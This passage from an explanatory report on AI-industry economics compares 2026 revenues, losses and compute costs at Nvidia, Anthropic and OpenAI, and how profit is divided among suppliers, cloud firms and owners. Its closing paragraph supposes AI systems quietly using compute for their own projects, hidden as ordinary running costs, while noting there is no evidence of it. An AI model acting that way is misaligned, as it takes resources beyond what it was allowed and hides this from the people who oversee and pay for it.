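| Company | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion | Company's quarterly results |
| Anthropic | Quarter to 30 September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | Filing for a share sale |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.6 billion | Net loss of $41.9 billion | Filing for a share sale |
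| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | Operating loss of $20.9 billion | Audited accounts, leaked to the press |

American companies must include audited annual accounts in such a filing, but quarterly figures are usually unaudited. The profit figures also measure different things, since an operating loss comes from running the business, whereas a net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts.

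Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Most of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and related contracts. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised. Under accounting rules, the company records that increase as a loss, although it was a gain for the investors who held the notes.

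Anthropic's operations have come close to breaking even. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss largely on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. The loss also includes about $2 billion of charges for matching donations to charity, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion.

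By Sacra's figures, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or $58 of every $100 in revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026) puts servers at 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre. If Anthropic's compute providers charged no more than cost, about $35 of the $100 would pay for servers. If Nvidia supplied all of those servers and made its usual profit, it would keep almost $20. This overstates Nvidia's share, since Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon. Anthropic itself had an operating loss of about $3 on the same $100. The estimate shows why a developer can grow very fast while its suppliers earn most of the profit.

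Cloud companies stand between the two, and their profits from AI are the hardest to isolate. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, but much of that came from ordinary computing. The payments cloud companies receive are easier to trace. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI, received close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in spending. Anthropic has promised about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute, to suppliers that include its investors Amazon and Google. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) warns that the company could struggle to pay if demand is close to its peak. Under these contracts, which run until 2045, compute suppliers have a claim on Anthropic's income before its shareholders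 do.

On these figures, the largest surplus goes to Nvidia, the maker of the scarcest input, as the theory of economic rent predicts. Competition has not yet reduced that surplus much. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that revenue rose by 103% over the year and net profit by 105%, so Nvidia kept about 56 cents of every dollar of revenue, slightly more than a year earlier. Some of that profit pays for past research and risk, and the accounts do not show how much is economic rent.

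Two signs suggest that the surplus could move away from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that shipments of Google's TPU chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nvidia has also raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and multiyear contracts for memory chips account for most of the latest increase. If memory stays scarce, its makers may be able to claim more of what Nvidia now earns.

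### A thin margin on a growing market

Falling prices have not kept revenue down. If the price of a given piece of work fell to a tenth and customers bought 130 times as much, revenue would grow 13-fold, about as much as Anthropic's did.

Goldstein and Salib extend this to a 2045 scenario in which the world economy has grown by 10% a year to $672 trillion and each of four AI companies takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, as in grocery shops, but each company still earns $100 billion a year. That is about 0.015% of the economy, but as much as the most profitable technology companies earn today. They chose the numbers to show that this combination is possible, not to forecast it. As with the AI bookkeepers' 2-cent margin, competition limits profit as a share of income but not the total amount.

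The profits in both the scenario and the accounts belong to people, because every company here has human owners, directly or through funds. The figures therefore show how people divide the returns among themselves as customers, shareholders, suppliers and staff. They are consistent with the human-ownership argument but barely test it, because no AI system was in a position to claim anything. Nvidia's profit would be the same whether AI systems were unable to save or had never had the chance.

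Published accounts also would not show whether AI systems had used compute for their own projects, because that compute would count as an ordinary running cost. There is no evidence that any did, but even 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure was about $99 million.
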